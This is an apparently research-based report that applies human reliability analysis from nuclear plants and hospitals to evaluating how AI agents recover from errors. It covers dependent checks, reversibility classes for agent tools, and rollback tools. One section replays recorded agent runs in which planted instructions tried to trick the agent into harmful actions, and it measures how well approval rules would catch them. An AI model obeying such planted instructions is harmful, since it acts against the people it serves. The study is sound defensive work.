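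The trees should make analysts' estimates more consistent, but analysts could still agree on a wrong number. Presley and colleagues wrote that users had received the trees well and had applied them in at least three analyses. They did not report whether the estimates had become more consistent or more accurate. They kept EPRI's existing time bands because they wanted to formalise what analysts already did.

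### Multiplying until the risk disappears

If the shop's agent had two independent checks that each missed 1% of its errors, the chance of an uncorrected error would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, which is one every 100 days. With high dependence at both checks, the chance is 0.01 × 0.505 × 0.505, or about 0.00255, which is 25 a day.

Nuclear risk assessment software drops accident sequences whose probability falls below a threshold, so a product that is too small can also remove a dangerous sequence from the results before a reviewer sees it.

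In its 2005 *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suggested that the combined probability of all human failures in one accident sequence should not fall below about 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, unless the analyst can justify a lower value. This limit is meant to account for rare events that analysts leave out but that could defeat several actions at once, such as an operator's heart attack.

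The NRC also told analysts to look for links between the actions, such as shared people, cues or procedures. If nearly all the links on its list are present, analysts should generally assume very high or complete dependence.

The floor can't replace that analysis. In the shop example, it would raise the estimate from one in a million to one in 100,000, or one uncorrected error every ten days. If dependence is actually high, the true figure is about 250 times larger than this raised estimate.

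Analysts disagree about whether to use a fixed floor at all. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) presents the case for each side. The arguments for a floor are that it keeps important sequences visible, offers some protection where analysts have handled dependence badly, and allows for causes that HRA methods don't model, such as illness or a poor safety culture.

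The usual probability floors, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, have no particular technical basis. Both are convenient because they match common decision thresholds, so whether a plant change is judged acceptable may depend on an arbitrary number. A floor can also give a sequence with two or three chances of recovery the same probability as one with four or five, so managers can't see where better training would help most.

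An analyst who applies a floor can also count the same risk twice. Suppose an accident can follow either of two sequences once it has started, and the same heart attack would make the operators fail in both. If the heart attack has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the analyst uses that as the floor for each sequence, adding the two gives 2 in 100,000. The correct total is 1 in 100,000, because the sum counts the same heart attack twice.

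Presley, Parry and colleagues recommend calculating the best estimate without a floor and then repeating the calculation with one. If the decision stays the same, the analyst records the result and stops. If it changes, the analyst finds the sequences responsible and writes down how the crew would respond and what could make all its actions fail. Presley and colleagues also suggest that the NRC may have meant its floor as a prompt to look for missed dependence, though many analysts treated it as an absolute limit. A floor is easier to defend as a test than as an estimate, because a test only needs the number to be cautious rather than correct.

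### Two hours with the same mistaken belief

In 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure, as designed, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the operators relied on the light, did not heed other indications and did not know the valve was open. The leak lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes. The operators could have stopped it by closing a backup valve, but the emergency procedure did not include a warning that coolant would keep escaping until they did.

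Under EPRI's time bands, more than 60 minutes for recovery counts as enough for independence. EPRI began developing the software that uses this rule in 2001, after the accident. For a crew with that much time and a nominal multiplier of 0.1, the rule would predict recovery in nine cases out of ten. One accident can't disprove that figure, because it might have been the tenth case, but it does show how a crew can have plenty of time and make little use of it. The misleading light stayed the same, and the operators discounted the readings that conflicted with it.

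EPRI's rule against crediting self-review when information is misleading would have helped here only if the analyst had foreseen that the light could mislead the crew. An analyst who classified the error as a lapse of attention could still have given full credit for the extra time.

Presley, Parry and colleagues now list a mistaken belief that lasts throughout an accident as a cause of dependent failures. They expect such a belief to require a serious underlying problem, such as faulty indications or errors in the procedures. They think symptom-based procedures have somewhat reduced the danger. These procedures tell operators how to respond to readings such as pressure and temperature, so the crew doesn't have to diagnose the accident correctly first.

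EPRI's newest method has a better reason for using one hour as the cutoff. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026) explain in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* that an emergency team or extra crew can arrive by then and help the operators reconsider their priorities. On that reasoning, the credit depends on the people who arrive.

### Double checks that were independent only on paper

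Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. In an independent check, each nurse works separately and doesn't tell the other what to expect. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes a study in which observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave more than 5,100 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of the doses, but the nurses did one for only 1% of those. For 93%, they shared information during the check.

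Double checks made no measurable difference where the policy required them. Observers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. Where double checks were optional, the rate was 29 per 100 doses with one and 37 without. The nurses chose which of those doses to double-check, so the difference may have had another cause. The study couldn't test whether independent checks work, because the nurses hardly ever performed one.

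Other research also gives little basis for assuming that checks are independent. Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy (2014), in *Paediatric nurses' adherence to the double-checking process during medication administration*, observed independent checks in 30% of cases at a children's hospital. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies, three of them of good quality. Only one of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they had separated independent checks from those in which one nurse had prompted the other.

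In *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?*, Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation in which 82 nurses from two hospitals checked medicines with planted errors, both alone and in pairs whose members checked independently. Across 640 opportunities to detect an error, the pairs did better overall, but the benefit depended on experience.

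| Clinical experience | Errors caught by a single check | Errors caught by an independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The apparent decline among less experienced nurses was small enough to be due to chance.

These results allow a rough estimate of dependence. A single check missed 33.7% of the errors, so two fully independent checks of that quality would miss 0.337 × 0.337, or about 11%. The pairs actually missed 22.3%. If the first nurse missed 33.7%, the second must have missed 0.223 / 0.337, or 66%, of the errors that remained. Yang and Park's formula then gives:

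a = (0.66 − 0.337) / (1 − 0.337) ≈ 0.49

That is almost exactly THERP's high level of dependence, even though the experimenters enforced independence. Some errors may have been hard for everyone to spot.

The nurses also checked less carefully in pairs, which psychologists call social loafing. Less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. The estimate of 0.49 therefore reflects both reduced effort and some errors being hard for both nurses to spot. THERP's formulas adjust only the error probability of the later action, so they don't account for the first person being less careful because a second check will follow.

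Accountability may reduce this effect. In the experiment reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people watched an automated system for failures, either alone or with a partner. Partners who expected the experimenters to judge only the team each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than one person's. Partners who expected individual feedback each performed about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person.

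In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) asked 198 people in pairs to identify trains on the wrong route. Here too, pairs who checked independently were more accurate than those who worked together. Evidence from simulations therefore supports independent checks, but the hospital observations show that staff may not carry them out even when a rule requires them. Nurses told Westbrook's team that independent checks were not feasible on busy wards.

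Westbrook recommends ending mandatory double-checking and letting nurses decide when a second check is worthwhile. Each second check takes about six to nine minutes that nurses could spend on other care. A US children's intensive care unit dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines, and researchers who followed 4,417 children over 40 months found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths. The result is encouraging, but one unit may not represent hospitals with different staff or equipment.

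### Looking for data and shared causes

Yang and Park's simulator experiment, which produced dependence estimates of 20% to 100%, shows how hard it is to replace judgement with data. Professional operators rarely made errors on the simplified simulator, so Yang and Park used student operators to get enough errors to study. But the industry needs to estimate the reliability of professionals.

Yang and Park also set N, the failure probability without dependence, to 0.001, which may have made dependence look stronger. The students failed the first action in the listed pairs in about 6% to 33% of trials. If N were really 0.1, the lowest estimate of dependence would fall from 20% to 11%, below THERP's moderate level. Yang and Park did not use the students' own failure rates because earlier actions might already have influenced them. An evaluator who wants to separate dependence from ordinary difficulty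 has to test the second action on its own.

Yang and Park also looked for task features that predicted dependence. Their preliminary regression estimated that dependence was 26 percentage points lower when two actions used different parts of the control display. It was 28 points higher when the actions involved different mental activities, which is the opposite of what an analyst might expect. They suggest that such pairs may be consecutive parts of one task, such as diagnosing a fault and then responding to it. The regression explained only about 37% of the variation, so these figures are better used to choose what to study next than to set credits.

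In 2025, EPRI completed a revision of how analysts treat dependence between human failures. Under its older approach, analysts searched through thousands or tens of thousands of combinations of failures and assumed full dependence unless they could justify less. Under the new method, called Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms, analysts start with a realistic cause that could make several actions fail together. They group those actions, write a short account of the shared cause and estimate its probability as a single event.

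Thornsbury and colleagues illustrate the method with seven actions that protect the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps. Two of them are chances to switch off the pumps, one early and one late, with failure probabilities of 0.0018 and 0.00057. Multiplying these gives about one in a million. The analysts then considered whether one cause could defeat all seven actions. They ruled out the error types in EPRI's original table, mainly because the crew had several alarms and several routes through the procedures.

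They did not conclude that the risk was close to zero. EPRI's new method adds a cause that the old table lacked, which is that the crew concentrates on the wrong problem. Thornsbury and colleagues mention a fire at the H.B. Robinson plant in which the crew overlooked cooling for the pump seals. The method assigns this cause a probability of 0.0005 when the crew has less than an hour to recover, and 0.00005 when it has more. The estimate for the seals is therefore 0.0005, nearly 500 times the product for the two chances to switch off the pumps.

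The new number still depends on judgement. EPRI began with 0.00001 from earlier guidance, raised it to 0.00005 because of uncertainty, and multiplied that by ten for short events because outside help might not arrive. The method's main advantage is that a reviewer can examine the proposed cause and plant staff can try to remove it. Peer reviewers in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws but asked for more documentation of how analysts identify these shared causes.

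EPRI also kept a minimum error probability to account for causes that analysts miss. The model includes this minimum as a single event connected to almost every human action after an accident begins. Because it is the same event each time, the software should count it only once, which would avoid the double counting that Presley, Parry and colleagues describe.

*Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) models shared causes with a network of conditional probabilities. An early failure raises the estimated chance that a shared condition, such as a confusing procedure, is present, and so raises the estimated chance that the next action will fail. The paper's example, in which a crew opens relief valves by hand after a power loss, compares modelling assumptions, so it doesn't establish how strong dependence is in real crews.

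The same reasoning explains why a check can do well in a test and badly in use. Suppose the refund policy is unclear for 2% of the shop's orders. The agent makes errors on 30% of the unclear orders and 0.4% of the clear ones, so its overall error rate is about 1%. A reviewer misses 60% of errors on unclear orders and 5% on clear ones. If a tester plants errors in randomly chosen orders, nearly all the planted errors will be in clear orders, and the reviewer will miss about 6% of them. But about 60% of the agent's real errors are on unclear orders, so the reviewer misses about 38% of the real errors. If the agent makes 100 errors a day, the shop would expect about six to go uncorrected, but the actual number would be about 38.

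### Inferences for evaluating agents

None of these studies tested AI agents, so the lessons for agents are inferences. The disagreement among nuclear analysts suggests that two evaluators should assign recovery credits separately from the same logs and compare them before calculating the total risk. If one gives a supervisor's review a multiplier of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.5, they should first agree on when to credit the review, for example only when the payment is still pending and the supervisor has opened the original order.

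Before multiplying recovery credits, an evaluator should look for a single cause that could make every check fail. In the shop, an outdated refund policy might mislead the agent, its reviewer and the supervisor. The evaluator should estimate that risk once for the whole system. Repeating the calculation with a lower limit on the combined failure probability would then show whether the safety decision depends on an extremely small estimate.

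Like the light at Three Mile Island, a tool's "success" message may mean only that the tool has accepted a request, not that it has made the change. Rereading the message adds no evidence, so a check should earn credit only if it reads the resulting state, such as the balance in the customer's account.

The hospital studies suggest measuring checks as people and agents actually perform them. Logs can show whether a reviewer opened the order before reading the agent's answer. The shop should also remeasure the agent's and the supervisor's error rates after adding another reviewer, because supervisors may take less care when they expect someone else to catch mistakes. Studies of people can't show whether an agent would do the same.

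When data are scarce, EPRI's search for shared causes is more useful to an agent evaluator than its default probabilities. The evaluator can describe how one cause might produce both an error and a failed check, then test cases where that cause is present. For the shop, those cases would be orders with unclear refund terms.

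## Actions that cannot be undone

Testing a check on orders with unclear refund terms shows whether it catches the agent's errors, but not whether anyone can still correct them. Suppose the shop's agent emails a customer's medical details to a stranger, and a reviewer spots the mistake one second later. The harm has already happened, so the non-recovery probability for that error is 1, however good the reviewer is.

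### The point of no return in a nuclear plant

HRA deals with irreversibility mainly by limiting the time in which a correction counts. *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that the NRC and EPRI jointly developed for control-room crews. In this method, the time window typically closes when the reactor core or another component is irreversibly damaged, and a correction after that point gets no credit.

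Recovery is possible because a crew's mistake usually doesn't end a safety function immediately. The time the crew has to correct it depends on the state of the plant. The steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, boil dry about an hour and a half after losing their water supply if the plant has run at full power for 18 months. If it has run at full power for only one month, they take about two hours. A crew that needs 100 minutes to notice and correct its mistake would be in time only in the second case.

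Some mistakes rule out recovery immediately. Xing and colleagues tell analysts to check whether doing steps in the wrong order prevents recovery, and give the example of starting a pump before opening the discharge valve that lets the water out. Opening the valve afterwards completes the missing step, but it won't repair a pump that has already overheated. They also warn that feedback on each step can't be relied on to correct a reversed order. The shop's agent would make a similar mistake if it deleted a customer's old record before confirming that the new one had saved. If it checked first, the old record would still be there after a failed save.

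The method is weaker on what are known in HRA as errors of commission, in which someone takes a wrong action rather than omitting a required one. After an omission, the plant continues on a course that analysts have usually already calculated, but a wrong action can put it on a different one. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that a risk model represents both kinds of error the same way unless it explicitly includes the consequences of the wrong action, even though the chance of recovery depends on those consequences. To include them, the analyst has to identify the specific wrong action and work out its effect on the plant, which risk assessments have generally not done.

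That gap matters for agents. If the shop's agent forgets a refund, the customer waits, but the shop can pay the next day. The errors that worry the shop most are wrong actions, such as paying a stranger, emailing the wrong person or deleting a record. An evaluator therefore can't apply the recovery figure for an omission at a nuclear plant to these errors. For each type of wrong action, the evaluator has to work out what changes and how long the change can be corrected.

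A correction that would have worked earlier can also do damage if it comes too late. Xing and colleagues mention that feeding water into a steam generator that is already hot and dry may rupture its tubes and lead to a release.

### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a classification for the actions of AI agents. The shop examples are this report's own.

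| Class | What recovery requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading an order |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Correcting an address before anyone uses it |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that leads to an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Refunding a duplicate charge |
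| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Restoring a colleague's access, which only an administrator can do |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing available restores or compensates for the effect | Emailing medical details to a stranger |

Exact restoration, which defines R1, has three requirements:

- Someone has recorded the full prior state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
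- The agent already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the change.

A log of every old address would meet the requirement for a record, but it wouldn't give the agent permission to edit the address or call back a courier who has already left.

The worst effect of an action determines its class, and an unknown action goes into R4 by default. To put a tool in a lower class, someone has to show that a particular use of it is safe. For example, a database request that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, can still call a function that changes data. The classification assumes that the tool works as requested, so it doesn't cover malfunctions.

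An evaluator can use an error's class to limit the credit for recovery, but the class does not give the probability of non-recovery. Errors in R4 get a multiplier of 1, which means no credit. Errors in R2 get the same multiplier once the harm has begun, because compensation isn't recovery. Errors in R3 earn credit only if there is evidence that the necessary person restores the state in time. For R1, the evaluator can use the agent's measured non-recovery probability, because a correction is possible but the agent still has to notice the error in time.

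### A deleted message that people have read

Suppose the agent answers a complaint on the shop's public page and includes the customer's home address. It notices after four minutes and deletes the reply. The shop has a record of the earlier page, and the agent has the authority to restore it, but readers may already have seen the address, and deleting the reply can't undo that. Waghmare and Sufi place any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even when the sender can delete the stored message.

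This rule is stricter than some harms require. If the reply had only given the wrong opening hours, a quick correction might have been enough. The advantage of the strict rule is that the classifier doesn't have to judge how sensitive each message is.

An evaluator who wants to credit an agent for deleting bad replies needs data on how soon outsiders read them. Deletion prevents this harm only if it happens before the first outsider reads the address. If 30% of public replies have a reader within four minutes, an agent that deletes every bad reply at the four-minute mark has a non-recovery probability of 0.3. If it overlooks some bad replies, the probability is higher.

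### A restored file that erases a colleague's work

An agent edits a shared document by mistake, and a colleague then edits it too. When the agent restores its saved copy of the original, it removes its own mistake but also erases the colleague's work.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of restoring a file in this situation. One put back the whole saved copy. Another did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third tried to merge the versions, removing the agent's edit and keeping later ones. The results were the same for all four versions of the test file they used.

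| Later edit by a colleague | Whole saved copy | Only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In a separate paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Restoration withheld, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's work erased | Restoration withheld, colleague's work kept | Restoration withheld, colleague's work kept |

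In a further scenario, the system couldn't save a copy beforehand. The classifier then treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it.

A test that only compares the file with its starting state would count the whole-copy method as a success every time. Suppose colleagues change 20% of files before the agent notices its error, and half of those changes overlap with the agent's edit. The whole-copy method would destroy someone's work in 20% of cases. Merging would leave the agent's error in place in 10% of cases until a person fixed it. The evaluator should check both whether the error is gone and whether later work survived.

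The same problem appeared in tests of Git, a program that records versions of files, and SQLite, a small database. Waghmare and Sufi ran six tools in 16 situations, with two test texts each. In Git, a saved change is called a commit, and the usual way to undo it is to step back by one commit. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, stepping back removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. In SQLite, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later, and left the database looking exactly as it had before the agent acted.

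Other failures did not involve colleagues. Undoing an ordinary Git commit restored everything the researchers measured, but undoing a commit that completed a merge of two lines of work restored the files and lost the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress. The registry had labelled the commit tool R1 without making an exception for merges. An SQLite update had already been committed to the database when the tool returned, so the database's rollback command did nothing. The update could be reversed only if someone had saved the old values first and nobody had changed the same row since.

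When the researchers closed a browser tab and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor. A label based only on the tool's name can't capture these differences.

*Revisable by Design (2026)* instead assigns each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which depends on the tools available and is known before the agent starts. This is convenient for planning, but the Git and browser results suggest that the ratio could be wrong for a particular run, because whether the same command was reversible depended on what else had happened.

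### A refund that comes after the harm

Suppose a shop's agent charges a customer 900 dollars twice, and the shop refunds the second charge two days later. In the meantime the customer's rent payment fails, and the landlord adds a late fee of 50 dollars. The shop can cover the financial loss by paying the customer another 50 dollars. But if the customer loses the flat, the shop may have no adequate way to compensate them.

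Waghmare and Sufi warn that a nominal refund doesn't by itself show that the consequences are limited. The duplicate charge belongs in R2 only if the shop knows what other losses the charge might cause and can cover them.

Whether a duplicate charge can be undone can differ from customer to customer. Suppose that among 100 duplicate charges, a refund settles 90, nine cost the shop extra fees, and one causes a loss that the shop can't make up for. Labelling the payment tool R2 would hide that one case. None of the 100 refunds earns recovery credit if it arrives after the harm.

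### How well the labels hold up

Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to draft labels for 536 tools from 20 servers, and Sufi then reviewed a selection of the labels. Each server is a collection of tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software.

| Class in the registry | Tools | Tools reviewed | Labels the reviewer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
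| R0 | 333 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 18 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 34 | 30 |

The irreversible class contains 115 tools, which is 21% of the registry and 57% of the tools that change anything. Sufi rated 148 of the 150 selected tools and left two undecided for lack of evidence. Sufi's ratings matched the registry in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and were lower in six.

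The review was not independent, because Sufi is a coauthor and an AI system proposed nearly all the ratings, most of which Sufi approved in batches. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't treat the 51% match rate as a measure of accuracy. The pattern of disagreement is still useful. The "no effect" and "irreversible" labels mostly stayed the same, while only one of the 31 restorable tools kept its label. Many of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would notice a change and who could reverse it. An evaluator should settle those questions before labelling anything, because R1 is the class that earns recovery credit.

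The classifier followed its rules in all 738 checks. The researchers derived the expected answers from those same rules, so the checks don't show whether the rules are right.

The existing labels in the Model Context Protocol can't replace Waghmare and Sufi's classes because they can't express compensation. They record whether a tool is read-only, can destroy data or reaches the outside world. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their classes, 118 of 481 comparable tools were classified differently than in the registry. For 61 of them, the difference changed whether the agent would need approval.

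### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. Of these, 1,209 were ordinary tasks. In the other 949, the material the agent read contained instructions planted to trick it into a harmful action. The researchers counted how often each rule would have made the agent ask for approval.

The researchers' rule requires confirmation before any action in R2 to R4. Once the agent has read any data, the rule also treats every action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. The researchers compared this rule with one that requires confirmation before every change and another that requires it only before severe actions. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

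| Rule | Harmful actions that would need approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility rule | 29 | 1,904 |
| Reversibility rule, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The reversibility rule covered 11 more harmful actions than asking before every change did, and it required nine more approval requests. All 11 depended on treating a web visit as a way for data to leave, which it can be because a web address can contain private information.

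The classification also didn't save people much work. The rule produced about 1.6 approval requests per ordinary run, almost exactly as many as asking before every change. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded would have needed no approval. Saving a copy before each suitable file edit would have removed only one request from the ordinary runs.

The replay can't measure how much harm the rule would prevent, because a real agent might have acted differently after a refusal, and a real person might have approved the harmful action. Waghmare and Sufi chose the situations in their recovery experiments to test particular claims, so the results don't estimate how often recovery works in general. They also made the later edits one at a time and didn't test what happens when two people save at the same moment.

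### A graded score instead of a class

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each action a score between 0 and 1. People first write rules specifying what would reverse each tool's effects. When an agent proposes an action, the system searches these rules for a sequence of steps that would undo it and checks those steps against the current records.

| What the rules offer | Score for the step |
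|---|---|
| An exact reversal | The rule author's confidence in the rule |
| A reversal that works under a condition | The same confidence if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Partial compensation | Confidence × (1 − loss) |
| Nothing, because the action uses something up or has an outside effect | 0 |

Suppose a rule's author assigns a confidence of 0.95 that rebooking compensates for a cancelled flight and a loss of 0.1 for the fee. The score is the confidence multiplied by one minus the loss, or 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The system refuses any action that scores below 0.80, so it allows this one. With a loss of 0.2, the score would be 0.76 and the system would refuse. A sequence of steps gets the score of its weakest step, so a single irreversible step reduces the score of the whole sequence to 0.

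A grade can separate a cheap compensation from an expensive one, while R2 contains both. The difference was smaller in practice, because the 979 plans that the system approved had only four different scores: 1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. The cutoff had a large effect in a separate set of decisions about airline bookings, where 37% had at least one option that passed at 0.80, but only 18% did at 0.85.

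The score combines someone's confidence in a rule with an estimate of cost. It doesn't measure whether the agent would notice an error, so it does not belong in the recovery formula. A score of 0.855 doesn't mean that the agent corrects 85.5% of its errors.

Kang and colleagues tested the system with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks, but five did worse on the shop tasks, and one of those fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The two models that had done best without the system did worse with it on both the airline and the shop tasks, so stronger current models might not benefit from it either.

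In the shop, the system often blocked returns and exchanges because they have outside effects, and this plausibly explains the losses there. Customers may legitimately ask for such actions even when they are irreversible.

Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. Kang and colleagues tried a version for the airline that accepted only exact reversals. The airline rules contained none, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet it gained 0.087 points over its own baseline, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. Refusing almost everything may have helped the weak model as much as the scores did. Kang and colleagues also note that task scores don't measure prevented harm.

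One weakness of both the fixed classes and the graded scores is that they rely on someone's claim that a particular step undoes an action. Kang and colleagues' system doesn't carry out the reversal to see whether it works. If the rules said that stepping back undoes any Git commit, the system would give full marks to the merge, even though Waghmare and Sufi found that stepping back couldn't fully restore it.

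### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how common irreversible actions are in real use. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls by agents that its customers had built. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to take irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

This is consistent with the 21% of tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry. An agent may have one tool for sending email and one for editing files, and use the editing tool a hundred times as often. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and Anthropic notes that sampling individual calls gives extra weight to work with many repeated edits.

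The classification is also limited because Claude judged individual calls rather than whole sessions, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons. Some calls may have come from tests with no real consequences, and people may have later reviewed the work of agents that seemed to act alone. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic expects more agents to move into riskier work.

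Irreversible actions can be a regular risk even when they make up a small share of an agent's calls. If an agent makes 200 calls per task and 0.8% of them are irreversible, it takes an average of 1.6 irreversible actions per task.

The figure also describes all actions, while a recovery credit needs the share of errors that are irreversible. If q is that share and r is the non-recovery probability for the remaining errors, then:

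overall non-recovery probability = q + (1 − q) × r

In the earlier shop example, q was 0.3 because of the emails and r was 0.1, which left 37 uncorrected errors a day. An evaluator who used Anthropic's 0.8% for q would expect only about 11. Better checks after the event can't bring the true figure below 30, because they can't undo the emails.

### If nothing is perfectly reversible

Critics can object that this category would include every action, since every action takes time and leaves a trace. For example, deleting a table in SQLite can leave behind an empty internal table that wasn't there before. If any difference makes an action irreversible, an evaluator can't use the label to tell which actions need more care.

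The evidence partly supports this objection. Sufi rejected the restorable label for 30 of 31 tools, and the reversibility rule required approval about as often as a rule that ignored reversibility. If the classes were read strictly enough, almost no errors would qualify for recovery credit.

Evaluators can judge whether an action was undone by first defining the harm and then deciding which leftover effects are acceptable. *Revisable by Design* excludes time and computing already spent from the state it tries to restore, because they can't be recovered and don't affect the decision. It calls an action irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensation would be too burdensome. Waghmare and Sufi checked whether Git's files and history were restored, and ignored timestamps and old internal records. They put creating a table in their R2 category because a harmless leftover can be acceptable.

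Human reliability analysis (HRA) has never required a recovery to return the plant to its earlier condition. Xing and colleagues define a failure by the function the crew fails to perform and by its consequences. Some correct emergency responses, such as cooling the reactor with impure water, have drawbacks that make crews reluctant to use them. Analysts still count these responses as successes if they prevent the damage being assessed.

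This reply is risky because an evaluator could define harm in whatever way gives the desired answer. If the definition covers only the agent's edit, restoring the whole saved file looks like a complete recovery, and the assessment omits the colleague's lost work. The evaluator should therefore write down the definition before testing any recovery.

It also matters who decides whether the remaining differences are acceptable. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, that is the party on whose authority the agent acts. For the shop's agent, that party is the shop, but the customer may pay the late fee. A shop that finds a week's delay in a refund acceptable should check whether its customers would agree.

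For a changed delivery address, the shop might define the harm as a parcel going to the wrong place, and accept a log entry and a few minutes with the wrong address on file. Under that definition, the change would be restorable until the courier collects the parcel. After that, someone would have to persuade the courier to redirect it, which puts the error in R3. If a violent former partner is at the wrong address, the harm is that the former partner learns where the customer shops or what the customer bought, and delivery makes the error irreversible.

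## Recovery by backups, rollback tools and other people

If a shop's agent enters the wrong address for a parcel, the agent, a program that compares addresses with recent orders, or a supervisor could correct it before the courier collects the parcel. A count of corrected errors doesn't show which of them made the corrections. An evaluator needs to know, because any of them can stop correcting errors when the shop changes how it runs the agent.

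Suppose the agent makes its usual 100 errors a day. It corrects 50 itself, an hourly program cancels another 25 mistaken refunds before they settle, and a supervisor corrects 15 more. Ten errors remain, so the non-recovery probability is 0.1. A second shop then adopts the same agent but has neither the program nor a supervisor. If it attributes all 90 corrections to the agent, it will expect ten uncorrected errors a day when there will actually be 50.

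| Source of recovery | Example in the shop | Changes that remove the credit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | It rereads a record and corrects the address | A new model or new instructions |
| The system around it | An hourly program cancels mismatched refunds; a backup keeps old records | A different host, or wider permissions that let the agent delete the backup |
| People | A supervisor reviews refunds; a hosting company's staff restore data | A night without staff, or more agents per supervisor |

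Many recoveries depend on more than one person or system. An agent may notice that it has deleted a file but need an administrator to restore it from a backup. The evaluator should credit the agent, the backup and the administrator together, because the recovery fails if any of them is missing.

### Checkpoints, logs and compensating actions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. Suppose the shop copies its customer database every midnight, and the agent scrambles 300 addresses at 3 p.m. An administrator stops new changes, loads the midnight copy and checks that the shop's software works with it. The 300 addresses are right again, but every order since midnight is missing.

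A transaction log can fill that gap. For each change, the database does three things:

1. It writes a log entry with the record's name, its old value and its new value.
2. It makes the change.
3. It marks the entry as complete.

The administrator can undo the agent's edits by working backwards from the newest entry and writing the old values back. Or they can load the midnight copy and repeat the logged changes up to 2:59 p.m., which brings back the day's orders without the scrambled addresses. Vanlightly's *Remediation* lists such logs among the techniques that agent builders could borrow from databases. Even when no program can reverse the entries, people can use them to repair the data by hand. But someone has to pick out the wrong entries, which is much harder if the agent and the supervisor share one account.

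A compensating action offsets effects outside the system. If a shop has charged a card twice, restoring its database won't return the customer's money. A program has to look up the second charge, check that nobody has refunded it yet, send the same amount back and record the refund beside the charge. Both the charge and the refund stay on the customer's statement. If a job had several steps, the program compensates for them in reverse order, for example by cancelling the courier before refunding the card.

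### Rewinding the agent and its files together

If a system restores only the files, the agent still remembers work that no longer exists. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a tool that saves the agent's context and its files together. It works as follows:

1. Each time the model is about to make a decision, the tool records the context and any changes to the files.
2. When the agent judges that it can't make further progress, it requests a rewind and chooses a checkpoint from a list that summarises what happened after each one.
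3. The agent writes a note about what it has learned, such as which command destroyed something.
4. The tool restores the files and the context to the chosen checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

In one test, an agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files. Six of the files were deliberately broken and had to stay unchanged. The agent ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote all six. Without a way to go back, it made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and it finished with nine of ten requirements met. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the originals back each time but lost its repairs, and after 26 restarts it had met eight requirements. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs, used the right setting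 and met all ten.

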